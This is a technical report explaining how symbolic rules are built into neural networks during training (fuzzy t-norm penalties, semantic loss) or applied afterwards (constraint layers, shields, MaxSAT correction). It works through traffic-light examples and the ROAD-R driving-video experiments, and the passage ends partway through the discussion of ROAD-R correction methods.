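# Neuro-symbolic integration: building symbolic rules into neural networks during training, compared with correcting their outputs afterwards

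## What it means to build rules into a neural network

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic knowledge, which people write down as rules, definitions or programs. *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape* (Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues) describes neural networks as excellent at perception but opaque, dependent on large amounts of data and unreliable when conditions change. It describes symbolic systems as interpretable and able to work with little data, but unable to learn from raw observations at scale.

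Symbolic rules can stop a neural network from contradicting common knowledge. For example, a self-driving car's vision network may label a traffic light as red and green at once. Engineers can write a logical constraint that rules this out. They can then train the network with the constraint, or leave training unchanged and use the constraint to correct the trained network's outputs.

The idea goes back to KBANN, which Shavlik and Towell presented in 1989. KBANN turned a set of if-then rules into a network, with known facts as input neurons and conclusions as hidden and output neurons, and then trained that network on data. A decade later, d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha's CIL²P could also handle rules that refer to one another in a circle. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) trace this history in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* and find that newer systems mostly constrain only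 the outputs. They also separate three aims of such constraints (better performance, learning from less data, and guaranteed compliance), and a method can achieve one without the others.

### Training, labels and constraints

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in pixel values and outputs a few numbers. To train the network, engineers run it on images for which people have recorded the right answers (the ground truth) and compute a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. *Artificial Neural Networks that Learn to Satisfy Logic Constraints* (2017) describes how many small steps of this kind gradually reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and running the network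 on new images is called inference.

The networks discussed here usually predict which of several labels, such as "red", apply to an image. The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the label counts as present if its score is above a threshold that the user picks, often 0.5. A prediction is the complete list of labels, each marked present or absent.

Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, use an example with four labels: traffic light, red, yellow and green. Their knowledge about traffic lights takes the form of four constraints, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

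- ¬TrafficLight ∨ Red ∨ Yellow ∨ Green
- ¬TrafficLight ∨ ¬Red ∨ ¬Yellow
- ¬TrafficLight ∨ ¬Red ∨ ¬Green
- ¬TrafficLight ∨ ¬Yellow ∨ ¬Green

Together they require a traffic light to show exactly one colour. Suppose a network scores a camera image as traffic light 0.9, red 0.6, yellow 0.1 and green 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts traffic light, red and green. This prediction satisfies three of the constraints but breaks the one that forbids red and green together. It is therefore inadmissible, because an admissible prediction must satisfy every constraint.

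Moving the threshold does not really help. At 0.58, this image would be labelled as a traffic light with red alone, which is fine, but at 0.65 it would be labelled as a traffic light with no colour, and the next image will have different scores anyway. The problem is common in practice. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 90% of the predictions six strong networks made on real driving video broke at least one constraint.

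Four labels allow 16 predictions, and 11 of them are admissible. Three of those have a traffic light with exactly one colour. The other eight have no traffic light, and some are odd, such as "red and green, no traffic light". They are admissible because all four constraints hold automatically when there is no traffic light. Excluding the odd ones would require a further constraint.

A constraint in this strict sense has to hold in every case. Giunchiglia and colleagues left "pedestrians should cross at crossings" out of their driving constraints because pedestrians often don't. Other methods allow exceptions by expressing such rules in weighted or fuzzy form, though Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, caution that the meaning of a "partially true" statement then needs careful interpretation. The literature may also call a constraint a requirement, a rule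 or background knowledge, and Fenske and colleagues complain that surveys of the field use different names for the same way of connecting the neural and symbolic parts.

### Where the knowledge enters

Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, sort methods by whether prior knowledge enters through the training data (as simulated street scenes, for instance), the structure of the network, the learning algorithm, or the final output. For logical constraints, the most important places are the training loss, the architecture, the output after training, and the weights after training, which this report adds to their scheme.

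In the loss, the constraints appear as a penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the violations)

The task loss measures disagreement with the ground truth, and λ sets the weight of the constraint penalty relative to it. The violation has to be a smooth quantity because training needs a gradient. For the constraint against red and green, one simple choice is to multiply the three scores that must not all be high: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.297. If training lowers the red score from 0.6 to 0.2, the product falls to 0.099. This penalty pushes all three scores down, including that of the colour actually lit, because only the task loss contains information about which colour is right. The penalty needs no ground truth, so engineers can compute it on unannotated images, which von Rueden and colleagues count as one of its attractions. It discourages violations during training, but the finished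 network may still commit them on new images.

The other way to impose constraints during training is to build them into the architecture. KBANN built the whole network out of rules. A more modest approach is to add a constraint layer, a final step that takes the network's scores and returns scores that satisfy all the constraints. The rest of the network can be of any kind.

Engineers can also wait until training is over and then correct each output. In the example, any of three single changes would make the prediction admissible: dropping red, dropping green, or dropping the traffic light. The constraints give no reason to choose one over another, so a sensible correction also uses the scores and drops green, whose score of 0.55 is closest to the threshold. Finally, engineers can change the weights of a finished network, usually as few as possible, so that a constraint holds on some set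 of inputs. This is called repair. Although it changes the weights, it is also post hoc, because the network has already learned its task without the constraint.

A constraint layer can be used during training or added afterwards. PiShield, the software package from the traffic-light example, builds such a layer from the number of labels and a file of constraints. To use it in training, the engineer appends it to the network's output, so that it corrects the scores before each weight update. To use it only at inference, the engineer passes a finished network's outputs through the same layer. The corrected scores satisfy the constraints either way. During training, the loss is computed on the corrected scores, so the weights adapt to having the layer on top. If the layer is added afterwards, the constraints have no effect on the weights. A method that uses a constraint layer is therefore post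 hoc unless the constraints influenced the weights while the network was learning.

### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Advocates of neuro-symbolic methods often promise that the resulting systems are verifiable. The word covers three quite different kinds of evidence.

Measurement gives the weakest assurance that a network follows its rules. Engineers run the network on a test set and calculate its consistency, the share of its predictions that are admissible. If 980 of 1,000 test images give admissible predictions, consistency is 98%. This statistical result applies to new images only to the extent that they resemble the test images. Training with a penalty in the loss provides no stronger assurance unless someone adds a further check.

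A guarantee by construction is stronger, and establishing it doesn't require a test set. If the last step of the calculation can only return admissible predictions, the constraints hold for every possible input, including images unlike anything in the training data. But the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the network predicts, so even a network with random weights will be 100% consistent if it has a constraint layer.

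Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a trained network has some property for all inputs in a stated set. Papi, in *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information*, illustrates its value with a medical example. Three classifiers decide from a patient's data whether the patient is diabetic, male or pregnant, and nothing in their training prevents them from classifying some combination of data as both male and pregnant. Testing reveals the contradiction only if a patient in the test set has that combination. Papi instead encodes the classifiers' weights as arithmetic constraints and uses a solver, a program that can check every possible combination of data values. In her preliminary experiments, Marabou, a solver specialised for neural networks, was much faster than a general-purpose one. In one version of her system, though, the number of attributes and of their possible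 values still limits what is feasible, and a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. Proofs about images therefore tend to cover small sets, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a slight change in each pixel.

A proof of that kind can show that the network still labels a photograph of a red light "red" after any of the slight changes in the set. It therefore relates the network's input to its output, which a constraint on the outputs cannot do. The four traffic-light constraints, for example, concern only combinations of labels, not the image.

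### Admissible and false

If the light in the example is actually green, the correction still drops "green", because it has the lower score, and returns "traffic light" and "red". This prediction satisfies all four constraints but is wrong.

The corrected prediction is arguably worse than the original. The original had three of its four labels right (traffic light, no yellow, green), while the corrected one has only two right. The correction also removed the contradiction, which another part of the car's software could have detected and used as a reason to treat the reading as unreliable. Von Rueden and colleagues mention that a system can discard a prediction that conflicts with known constraints, or mark it as suspicious, instead of correcting it. That may be a better use of the constraints for a car that can slow down and look again.

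Whether correction can lower accuracy depends on how errors are counted. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (2024) proves that one correction method, which picks the most probable admissible prediction at inference, never lowers a network's accuracy. The proof counts a prediction as right only if all its labels are right. If the constraints are true, an entirely right first choice is already admissible, so the correction leaves it unchanged. In the green-light case, the prediction is wrong both before and after correction, so accuracy by this measure stays the same, but scoring each label separately would show the damage. Both measures are legitimate, so a claim that correction never does harm is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

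A network can satisfy its constraints and still be inaccurate. A program that returned "traffic light, red" for every image, for example, would always satisfy them. Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer violations unless the network is perfect. Among the six networks that Giunchiglia and colleagues tested on driving video, higher accuracy did not go with fewer violations, and one of the more accurate networks broke constraints more often than a less accurate one. A subtler failure is the reasoning shortcut, in which a network obeys the constraints and gives correct final answers, but its intermediate concepts do not mean what its designers intended.

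The constraints themselves can also be wrong. In Britain, a traffic light shows red and amber together just before it turns green. The constraint against red and yellow (amber) together would make a correct prediction of this signal incorrect, and a network that guarantees the constraint by construction would do this every time. Oneto and colleagues list the assumption that constraints hold everywhere among the field's open problems, along with the work of writing and maintaining constraints.

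### The reasons people give for each approach

The basic argument for using constraints in training is that the network can learn from them. Giunchiglia and colleagues expect such networks to understand the problem better and perform better, and recommend the approach to people who know their model well and want to improve it. Correcting outputs afterwards changes individual results but doesn't change the weights that led the network to produce outputs that break the rules.

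In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) add an argument about testing. Many tools for finding a system's worst failures use gradients. They compute how a small change in the input would change the output, and follow that direction until the system fails. A separate program that runs after the network hinders these tools if no gradient can pass through it. If the symbolic reasoning is differentiable and part of training, the tools can work on the whole system. This seems right to me, but it is an argument against non-differentiable programs rather than against late correction.

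PiShield's constraint layer must let gradients through when it is used during training. Engineers can apply the same gradient-based tools to a layer that does this, even when they add it to a network that has already been trained.

The experiments of Richards and colleagues also only partly support the argument. They compared purely neural networks with systems in which a differentiable logic program, written in the language Scallop, did the reasoning. The tasks included adding handwritten digits and classifying leaves by shape, margin and texture. The neuro-symbolic systems were more robust on tasks that involved known arithmetic operations and many inputs, but not on all tasks. When they had learned shortcuts, they were easier to attack than neural networks of equal accuracy. No system in the comparison received its constraints after training, so the results cannot show that training-time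 integration is better than post-hoc correction.

The case for correcting a network's outputs afterwards is mostly practical. A company may be unable or unwilling to modify a model it owns, or may have bought one whose weights the vendor keeps secret. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) argue that correction is often the only viable option in such cases, and also when retraining is too expensive. They study neural networks that control machines, and add a small program, called a shield, that checks each command before it takes effect. For a quadcopter, the shield uses a simple linear formula to compute a safe command from the current angle and angular velocity. If the network's command differs from the safe one by more than 0.59, the shield substitutes the safe one. The shield needs access only to the network's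 inputs and outputs, not its weights.

Shields take time and memory, and they sometimes overrule a safe command. Shi and colleagues report that their shields intervene less often than those of the best earlier method, by a factor of 1.5 on average.

The analogy with perception is also imperfect. A quadcopter's shield can fall back on a command that its designers have verified as safe, and it doesn't matter much whether that command is the best one. Traffic-light recognition has no such fallback. No simple formula computes the true colour from the pixels, which is why the network is needed, so the correction has to rely on the same scores that produced the contradiction.

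Engineers with full access to a model can use both approaches, training it with the constraints and also correcting its outputs. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) recommends writing the requirements down at the start of development, so that they can shape every later phase and be revised as those phases proceed. A company that buys a closed model gets it after most of those phases are over, so it can only correct the outputs.

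## Rules as a penalty in the training loss: semantic loss

A penalty in the training loss has to be smooth, but a logical constraint either holds or fails. In the traffic-light example, the rule is that a light is never red and green at once, and the scores are 0.6 for red and 0.55 for green. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction breaks the rule, and it still does if training lowers green to 0.54. A count of broken constraints stays the same after such a small change, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

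### Fuzzy logic and its t-norms

In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Each score then serves as the degree to which its label is true, and "not red" has the degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For "red and green" there are several possible formulas, known as t-norms. They all agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they differ in between. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, list the three most common ones. The penalty for the rule is the degree to which "red and green" is true:

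| T-norm | Degree of "A and B" | Penalty at red 0.6, green 0.55 | Scores that the penalty pushes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | 0.33 | Both, green slightly harder |
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | 0.55 | Green only |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.15 | Both equally, until they add up to 1 |

The slopes of the three penalties matter more than their sizes. With the product, the slope for each score is the other score, so the penalty pushes green down with a strength of 0.6 and red with a strength of 0.55. With Gödel's t-norm, only the smaller score counts, which here is green's, so a small change to red has no effect. The penalty then lowers only the green score, which is the wrong correction if the light is in fact green.

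The Łukasiewicz penalty reaches zero once the two scores add up to 1, when at most one of them can be above 0.5. This works well for a rule about two labels, but not for one about three. The full constraint in the example also involves the traffic-light label, and its penalty is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.55 − 2 = 0.05. If training lowers each score by 0.02, the penalty disappears, but all three labels are still above the threshold, so the prediction still violates the constraint.

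The product penalty can be tiny for a long constraint even when the network clearly breaks it. The longest constraint in the driving data that Stoian and colleagues use involves 15 labels. If all 15 are on the wrong side of the threshold at 0.6, the product penalty is 0.6^15, or about 0.0005. The Gödel penalty is still 0.6, but it corrects only one label at a time. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) describes both problems, and Rinaldi and Serafini list them again in *sLTN* (2026).

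Gödel's t-norm can also leave training stuck between two rules. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) gives the example of "a or b" and "not a, or c", starting from low scores for all three. The first rule is less satisfied, so training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second rule becomes the less satisfied one, and training lowers a again. Training never raises b or c, which would satisfy both rules. From random starting scores, it found the best solution in only 88.8% of cases.

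According to *logLTN* (2023), earlier analysis found the product the most suitable of these operators for gradient-based training. In Stoian and colleagues' driving experiments, however, the product mostly brought negligible gains.

A more basic problem is that a fuzzy penalty depends on how the rule is written. "Exactly one colour" can be written as "at least one colour, and no two together". At the example's scores, the Łukasiewicz formulas give this a truth degree of 0.85, so the penalty is 0.15. The rule can also be written as "red alone, or yellow alone, or green alone", which means the same thing but has a truth degree of 0 and a penalty of 1. This is because "red alone" gives 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.45 − 2, which is below zero, and the other two are lower still. The second version also has no gradient at these scores, so its penalty doesn't change the network's weights.

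### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, removed this dependence by treating the scores as probabilities. Imagine drawing each label at random, independently of the others, with its score as the chance that it is present. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the labels drawn this way satisfy all the constraints:

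semantic loss = −ln (sum of the probabilities of all admissible predictions)

In the traffic-light example, the probability of drawing no traffic light is 0.1, and all eight such predictions are admissible. The other three admissible predictions have a traffic light and one colour:

- red alone: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.219
- yellow alone: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.016
- green alone: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.178

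The total is 0.513, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.513 = 0.667. If every draw satisfied the constraints, the probability would be 1 and the loss 0.

For the single rule "not both red and green", the probability of a violation is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, the same as the product penalty. The two methods give different results when several constraints share labels. Multiplying the fuzzy degrees of the four traffic-light constraints gives 0.540 instead of 0.513, because it treats the constraints as independent even though they all concern the same light.

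Two ways of writing the same constraints allow the same predictions, so they have the same semantic loss. Xu and colleagues also prove that semantic loss is the only function, apart from a constant factor, that meets a list of requirements. For example, a stricter constraint must never have a lower loss, and a constraint that fixes one label must give the usual loss for an annotated label. The proof makes semantic loss a principled choice if one accepts the requirements, which include treating the labels as independent, but it doesn't show that training with semantic loss works well.

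The loss can also push in the wrong direction. In the example, lowering the green score by 0.1 reduces the loss from 0.667 to 0.629, and lowering red by the same amount reduces it to 0.644, but lowering *traffic light* by that amount reduces it to 0.567. The easiest way to satisfy the constraints is to predict that there is no traffic light, since all four then hold automatically. The task loss counteracts this on annotated images, but images without annotations have no task loss to do so.

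### Counting with a circuit

Adding up the probabilities of all admissible predictions is called weighted model counting. Four labels give 16 possible predictions, but the 41 labels of the driving data give about 2.2 trillion, and training would have to repeat the sum for every example at every step. No known method is fast for every set of constraints. Even finding out whether any admissible prediction exists can be very hard, and computing the sum is at least as hard.

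Xu and colleagues therefore compile the constraints into a circuit before training starts. A circuit is a network of "and" and "or" gates with the labels as inputs. The traffic-light constraints can be arranged like this:

no traffic light, or (traffic light and (red alone, or (no red and (yellow without green, or green without yellow))))

To get the probability, the computer replaces each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition, then works from the inside out. Yellow without green has probability 0.045 and green without yellow has probability 0.495, for a total of 0.54. Multiplying by 0.4 for "no red" gives 0.216, and adding 0.243 for red alone gives 0.459. Multiplying that by 0.9 for the traffic light gives 0.413, and adding 0.1 for no traffic light gives 0.513 again.

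This replacement works only because the circuit has two properties. The inputs of an "and" gate never share a label, so their probabilities multiply. The inputs of an "or" gate can never be true together, so their probabilities add. The original constraints don't have the second property. For "not red or not green", adding 0.4 and 0.45 gives 0.85, but the correct probability is 0.67, because the sum double-counts the case where both colours are absent.

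One pass up the circuit computes the loss and one pass down computes its gradient, both in time proportional to the circuit's size. The hard part is compiling the circuit, which happens once. The circuit is small for some constraints, such as "exactly one of n classes", but may be too large to build for others. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* points out that methods using the constraints only at inference can avoid the sum, because they need only the most probable admissible prediction.

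### The first experiments: few labels, many images

Xu and colleagues first tested the idea on image classification, where the only constraint is that each image belongs to exactly one class. Though it seems obvious, this constraint is worth teaching because it can be applied to unlabeled images. They kept the labels for a small, balanced selection of training images, removed the labels from the rest, and added semantic loss with a small weight (λ = 0.005).

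On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, semantic loss raised the accuracy of a plain network trained with 100 labelled images from 78.5% to 98.4%. Ladder networks, the leading method for this kind of task at the time, reached 98.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing, semantic loss raised accuracy with 100 labels from 69.5% to 86.7%, compared with 81.5% for the ladder network. These are averages over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, semantic loss raised accuracy with 4,000 labels from 77.1% to 81.8%, but Xu and colleagues had the computing resources for only one run. By the time they published, another method had beaten that result by 5 points.

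Most of the gain on MNIST probably has little to do with logic. If labels are drawn independently, exactly one class is certain to be chosen only when one class has a score of 1 and the others have 0. The loss therefore pushes the network towards a confident prediction on every unlabelled image. Xu and colleagues also tried an older penalty that encourages confident predictions without any logical constraint, and it reached 96.3%, about nine-tenths of the improvement. Unlike that penalty, semantic loss can also be applied to constraints that have no such simple substitute.

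When all the training images had labels, semantic loss made almost no difference (99.36% accuracy against 99.34% on MNIST). The labels already satisfied the constraint, so a network that fitted them had nearly zero semantic loss.

Xu and colleagues then chose two tasks with much harder constraints. In one, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the constraint required the marked edges to form a path between them. In the other, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, given that person's ranking of six other kinds.

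| Task | Measure | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | Valid path | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| Grid path | Entire answer right | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Grid path | Individual labels right | 85.9% | 83.1% |
| Sushi ranking | Valid ranking | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Sushi ranking | Entire answer right | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Sushi ranking | Individual labels right | 75.8% | 72.4% |

The constraints clearly helped here, making far more answers entirely right. But accuracy on individual labels fell slightly. Even after training with the penalty, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were invalid, and most of the valid ones were wrong.

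### What a 2026 comparison found

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues ran a broader test in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (October 2026). They mainly wanted to find out whether large language models can turn a plain-English description into logical constraints, so that users don't need an expert to write them. They assembled 18 tasks for this, and also trained networks on each task with and without semantic loss. The table shows some of the results with the correct, human-checked constraints. F1 is an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed labels and false alarms.

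| Task | What the constraints require | Consistency, without → with | F1, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | The sum matches the two digits | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays | The severity code matches the number of findings | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Driving video | 243 constraints on road events | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
| Restaurant reviews | The verdict follows from five ratings | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
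| Kandinsky patterns | Two pictures share a pattern of shapes or colours | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Sudoku | The grid is a correct 4 × 4 solution | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| Sushi ranking | The ranking is valid | 0.06 → 0.88 | 0.16 → 0.18 |

Semantic loss improved consistency on most tasks where there was room for improvement, but rarely brought it to 1. It had almost no effect on the Kandinsky patterns, whose constraints take 129,648 clauses to write out. A layer that enforces the same kind of constraints by construction had no violations. F1 hardly changed except on sudoku. On the sushi task, the network learned to produce valid rankings 88% of the time but remained almost as bad as before at predicting people's preferences.

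The sudoku figures are uncertain because consistency varied a lot between the five runs of each experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Bortolotti and colleagues also repeated the experiment with constraints written by language models. Two of these sets were logically equivalent to the correct one but gave higher consistency, up to 0.42. Since semantic loss depends only on what the constraints mean, the difference is probably mostly due to chance. The weight λ was also 1 on every task, so tuning it for each task might have given better results.

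The best language model tested, gpt-oss-120b, wrote usable constraints for all 18 tasks when given a detailed description of each, and 16 of the 18 sets were exactly equivalent to the correct ones. With shorter descriptions, it wrote 16 usable sets, of which 9 were equivalent. The study tested only open-weight models with at most 117 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

Constraints that were too strict generally did more harm than constraints that were too loose. On a simpler version of the Kandinsky task, the small model qwen3-8b wrote constraints that allowed only 2% of the admissible predictions. Training with them reduced consistency from 0.66 to 0.43, even though every prediction that satisfied them would also have satisfied the correct constraints. The strict constraints ruled out most of the annotated answers, so the task loss and the penalty conflicted, and the network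 fit neither the annotations nor the constraints well.

### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

Training adds the penalty to the task loss, and the network settles where the total is lowest. The British red-and-amber signal shows what this means when the two disagree. Suppose the training images are correctly annotated with both colours, but a constraint forbids the pair. If r and y are the two scores, the total loss for this pair is

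−ln r − ln y − λ ln(1 − r × y)

and it is lowest when r × y = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the product is 0.5, which is what two scores of 0.71 give, for example. Both are above the threshold, so the network still breaks the constraint. With λ = 0.005, as in the first image experiments, the product is 0.995 and the constraint has almost no effect. A larger λ enforces the constraint more strictly, at the expense of the annotations.

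The compromise helps here because the constraint is wrong. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) say that an advantage of putting knowledge in the loss is that training can find a reasonable compromise when data and knowledge conflict. They also acknowledge that the trained network often doesn't encode the knowledge exactly. This makes the method unsuitable for a safety rule that must never be broken.

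Even without any conflict, the penalty acts only on the images used in training, so a network with zero semantic loss on all of them can still contradict itself on a new one. Adding unlabelled images covers more situations, but can't cover them all. A moderately low loss also doesn't guarantee that the most probable prediction is admissible. In the traffic-light example, the admissible predictions have a total probability of 0.513, but the most probable single prediction is still the inadmissible "traffic light, red and green". Even perfect consistency would not rule out reasoning shortcuts, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

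Adding a constraint can do more than strengthen the penalty, and its effects on the loss can be hard to predict. Suppose an engineer excludes odd predictions such as "red and green, no traffic light" by adding the rule that a colour requires a traffic light. The probability of an admissible prediction then falls from 0.513 to 0.429 and the loss rises from 0.667 to 0.846, as one would expect. But training could previously reduce the loss by lowering the traffic-light score, and now it has to raise that score. This is easy to check by hand with four labels, but with 41 labels and 243 constraints, nobody can tell from reading a new constraint which scores it will move.

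In this example the change is an improvement, since there probably is a traffic light in the picture, but adding a constraint isn't guaranteed to help in general. d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that the field still lacks general conditions under which adding knowledge to a network helps it learn, so engineers have to train with the new constraint and measure the result.

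## ROAD-R: rules in the loss, on the output, or both

Giunchiglia and colleagues used ROAD-R, a dataset of driving videos with logical constraints, to make the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They trained six object detectors with and without a constraint penalty, corrected the outputs of both versions, and measured accuracy and constraint violations. The 2023 journal version has the final figures.

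### The videos and the 243 constraints

ROAD-R extends an older dataset, ROAD, which contains 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car in Oxford. Annotators drew a box around each road user and traffic light in each frame, and gave each box labels from a set of 41. Ten labels name the agent (such as pedestrian, bus or traffic light), 19 describe what it is doing (such as braking, turning left or showing red) and 12 describe where it is. A typical box might have the labels "pedestrian", "moving away" and "right pavement".

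Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote a first list of constraints by hand. They removed those that followed logically from others, then used a solver to find and drop any constraint that an annotated box violated. This left 243:

- 214 constraints forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green.
- 27 constraints say that one label needs another. For example, anything waiting to cross is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and a car must be doing something.
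- One constraint requires every box to have an agent, and another requires every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

Of the 2.2 trillion possible predictions, 4,985,868 are admissible, or roughly one in 441,000.

The last filtering step makes the constraints agree with the annotations, but not necessarily with reality. Giunchiglia and colleagues had to drop "an agent cannot move towards the car and away from it at once" because some annotations mistakenly included both labels. A false constraint can also pass the filter. The list forbids red and amber together, although British traffic lights do show both. This constraint survived because no annotated box has both labels, so the annotators either never saw this signal or gave it only one colour.

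Some constraints make sense only if you know how the labels are defined. For example, the list includes "A cyclist cannot brake", presumably because the label "brake" refers to a vehicle whose brake lights are on. Giunchiglia and colleagues say the constraints should ideally be written before the data is annotated, which would make annotation easier and allow a check for errors.

### Six detectors and their score

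All six detectors are versions of a network called 3D-RetinaNet, which takes in eight video frames at a time. Packo (2024), in *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, explains that the network starts with many preset boxes, called anchor boxes, spread over each frame. It shifts each one to fit a possible object and gives it a score for every label. It then discards boxes with very low scores and any duplicates that overlap a better box.

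The detectors differ in how they combine information over time. C2D pools features across frames, while I3D uses filters that span both space and time. RCN, RCLSTM and RCGRU carry information from one frame to the next, and SlowFast processes the video at two frame rates.

The accuracy score is frame mean average precision, or f-mAP. A detected box counts as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with an annotated box reaches a set minimum. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Giunchiglia and colleagues report results for minimums of 0.5 and 0.75.

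For each label, the evaluation sorts the detected boxes from highest to lowest score. At each box in the list, it computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of annotated objects found so far). Average precision summarises the two in one number, and f-mAP is its mean over all labels and frames. A perfect detector would get 100. Without constraints, the six detectors got between 27.57 and 30.78 at IoU 0.5, and between 12.66 and 16.64 at IoU 0.75.

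f-mAP depends on the order of the boxes and not on any threshold, whereas the constraints apply to the labels above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a correction that lowers "green" from 0.55 to 0.499 removes the label, so the car would no longer be told that the light is green. The correction hardly moves that box in the list of green lights, so f-mAP barely changes.

A later competition, announced in NeurIPS's *ROAD-R 2023* (2023), used a different measure. Its instructions, *Getting Started*, describe a task scored by F1, with a check that the predictions satisfied all the requirements. F1 is computed from the labels a system outputs, so it seems a better fit for judging corrections.

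### Contradictions or missing labels?

More than 90% of the unconstrained detectors' predictions broke a constraint at every threshold that Giunchiglia and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.9. All six detectors labelled some traffic lights both red and green, but this mistake probably accounts for a small part of the 90%.

A box with no labels breaks only two constraints, the one that requires an agent and the one that requires a location. Every other constraint contains at least one "not", so an empty prediction satisfies it. Most predictions in the experiment also broke roughly two constraints. That could be a coincidence, but the effect of the threshold is further evidence that labels were missing. If red and green are both above 0.9, they are also both above 0.1, so raising the threshold can only remove violations of the 214 constraints that forbid pairs. Yet the share of inadmissible predictions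 rose to 99% at a threshold of 0.9, so the increase must come from missing labels.

So most violations at high thresholds are probably omissions, such as a box without an agent or a car without a location. This is an inference, because Giunchiglia and colleagues don't break the violations down by type. Two of the three constraints they illustrate with pictures involve a missing agent. At a threshold of 0.1, where far more labels count as present, contradictions may well be common.

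The distinction matters for safety because a car's software can ignore an empty box as if nothing had been detected, but it has to decide how to respond to a traffic light labelled both red and green.

### Nine variants of each detector

Giunchiglia and colleagues built nine constrained versions of each detector, 54 in all. Three versions add a penalty to the training loss, using the product, Gödel or Łukasiewicz t-norm. The penalty is

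α × (sum over all 243 constraints of 1 − degree of truth)

where α sets its weight, like λ earlier. They tried α = 1, 10 and 100, and 100 never gave the best result.

Another three versions leave training unchanged and correct the trained detector's predictions. The remaining three each combine one of the penalties with the most successful correction.

Giunchiglia and colleagues correct a prediction by solving a weighted MaxSAT problem, which has hard conditions that the answer must satisfy and soft conditions that each carry a penalty if broken. The hard conditions are the 243 constraints, and the soft conditions are the detector's own 41 decisions, such as "red is present" and "amber is absent". The corrected prediction is the one that satisfies all the constraints with the lowest total penalty.

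No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind quickly, but with these constraints the solver MaxHS needed at most about a millisecond. When the solution changes a label, the program moves that label's score 0.001 past the threshold.

The three corrections differ in what they charge for changing a label:

- Minimal distance charges 1 for every label, so it changes as few labels as possible.
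- The average-precision method charges the detector's average precision for that label. In the poster Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, in *Deep Learning with Requirements*, explain that it is better to correct labels on which the model makes many mistakes.
- The combined method multiplies average precision by the detector's confidence in the decision. The confidence is the score if the label is present, and 1 minus the score if it is absent.

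In the traffic-light example, the scores are 0.9 for traffic light, 0.6 for red, 0.1 for amber and 0.55 for green, with a threshold of 0.5. Under ROAD-R's constraints, dropping "traffic light" is not a solution, because only traffic lights can show a colour. The correction has to drop red or green. Suppose the detector's average precision is 0.40 for red and 0.42 for green:

| Correction | Cost of dropping red | Cost of dropping green | Result |
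|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal distance | 1 | 1 | Either one |
| Average precision | 0.40 | 0.42 | Green light |
| Average precision × confidence | 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.240 | 0.42 × 0.55 = 0.231 | Red light |

The minimal-distance method leaves the choice to the solver. With these figures, the average-precision method would drop red for every light labelled both red and green, even one with a score of 0.99 for red and 0.51 for green. Only the combined method takes the image into account.

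Giunchiglia and colleagues chose these penalties to protect f-mAP, not to reflect how dangerous each error is. The MaxSAT method allows any positive penalties, so an engineer could set a high one for dropping "red", because mistaking a red light for green is usually worse than the reverse.

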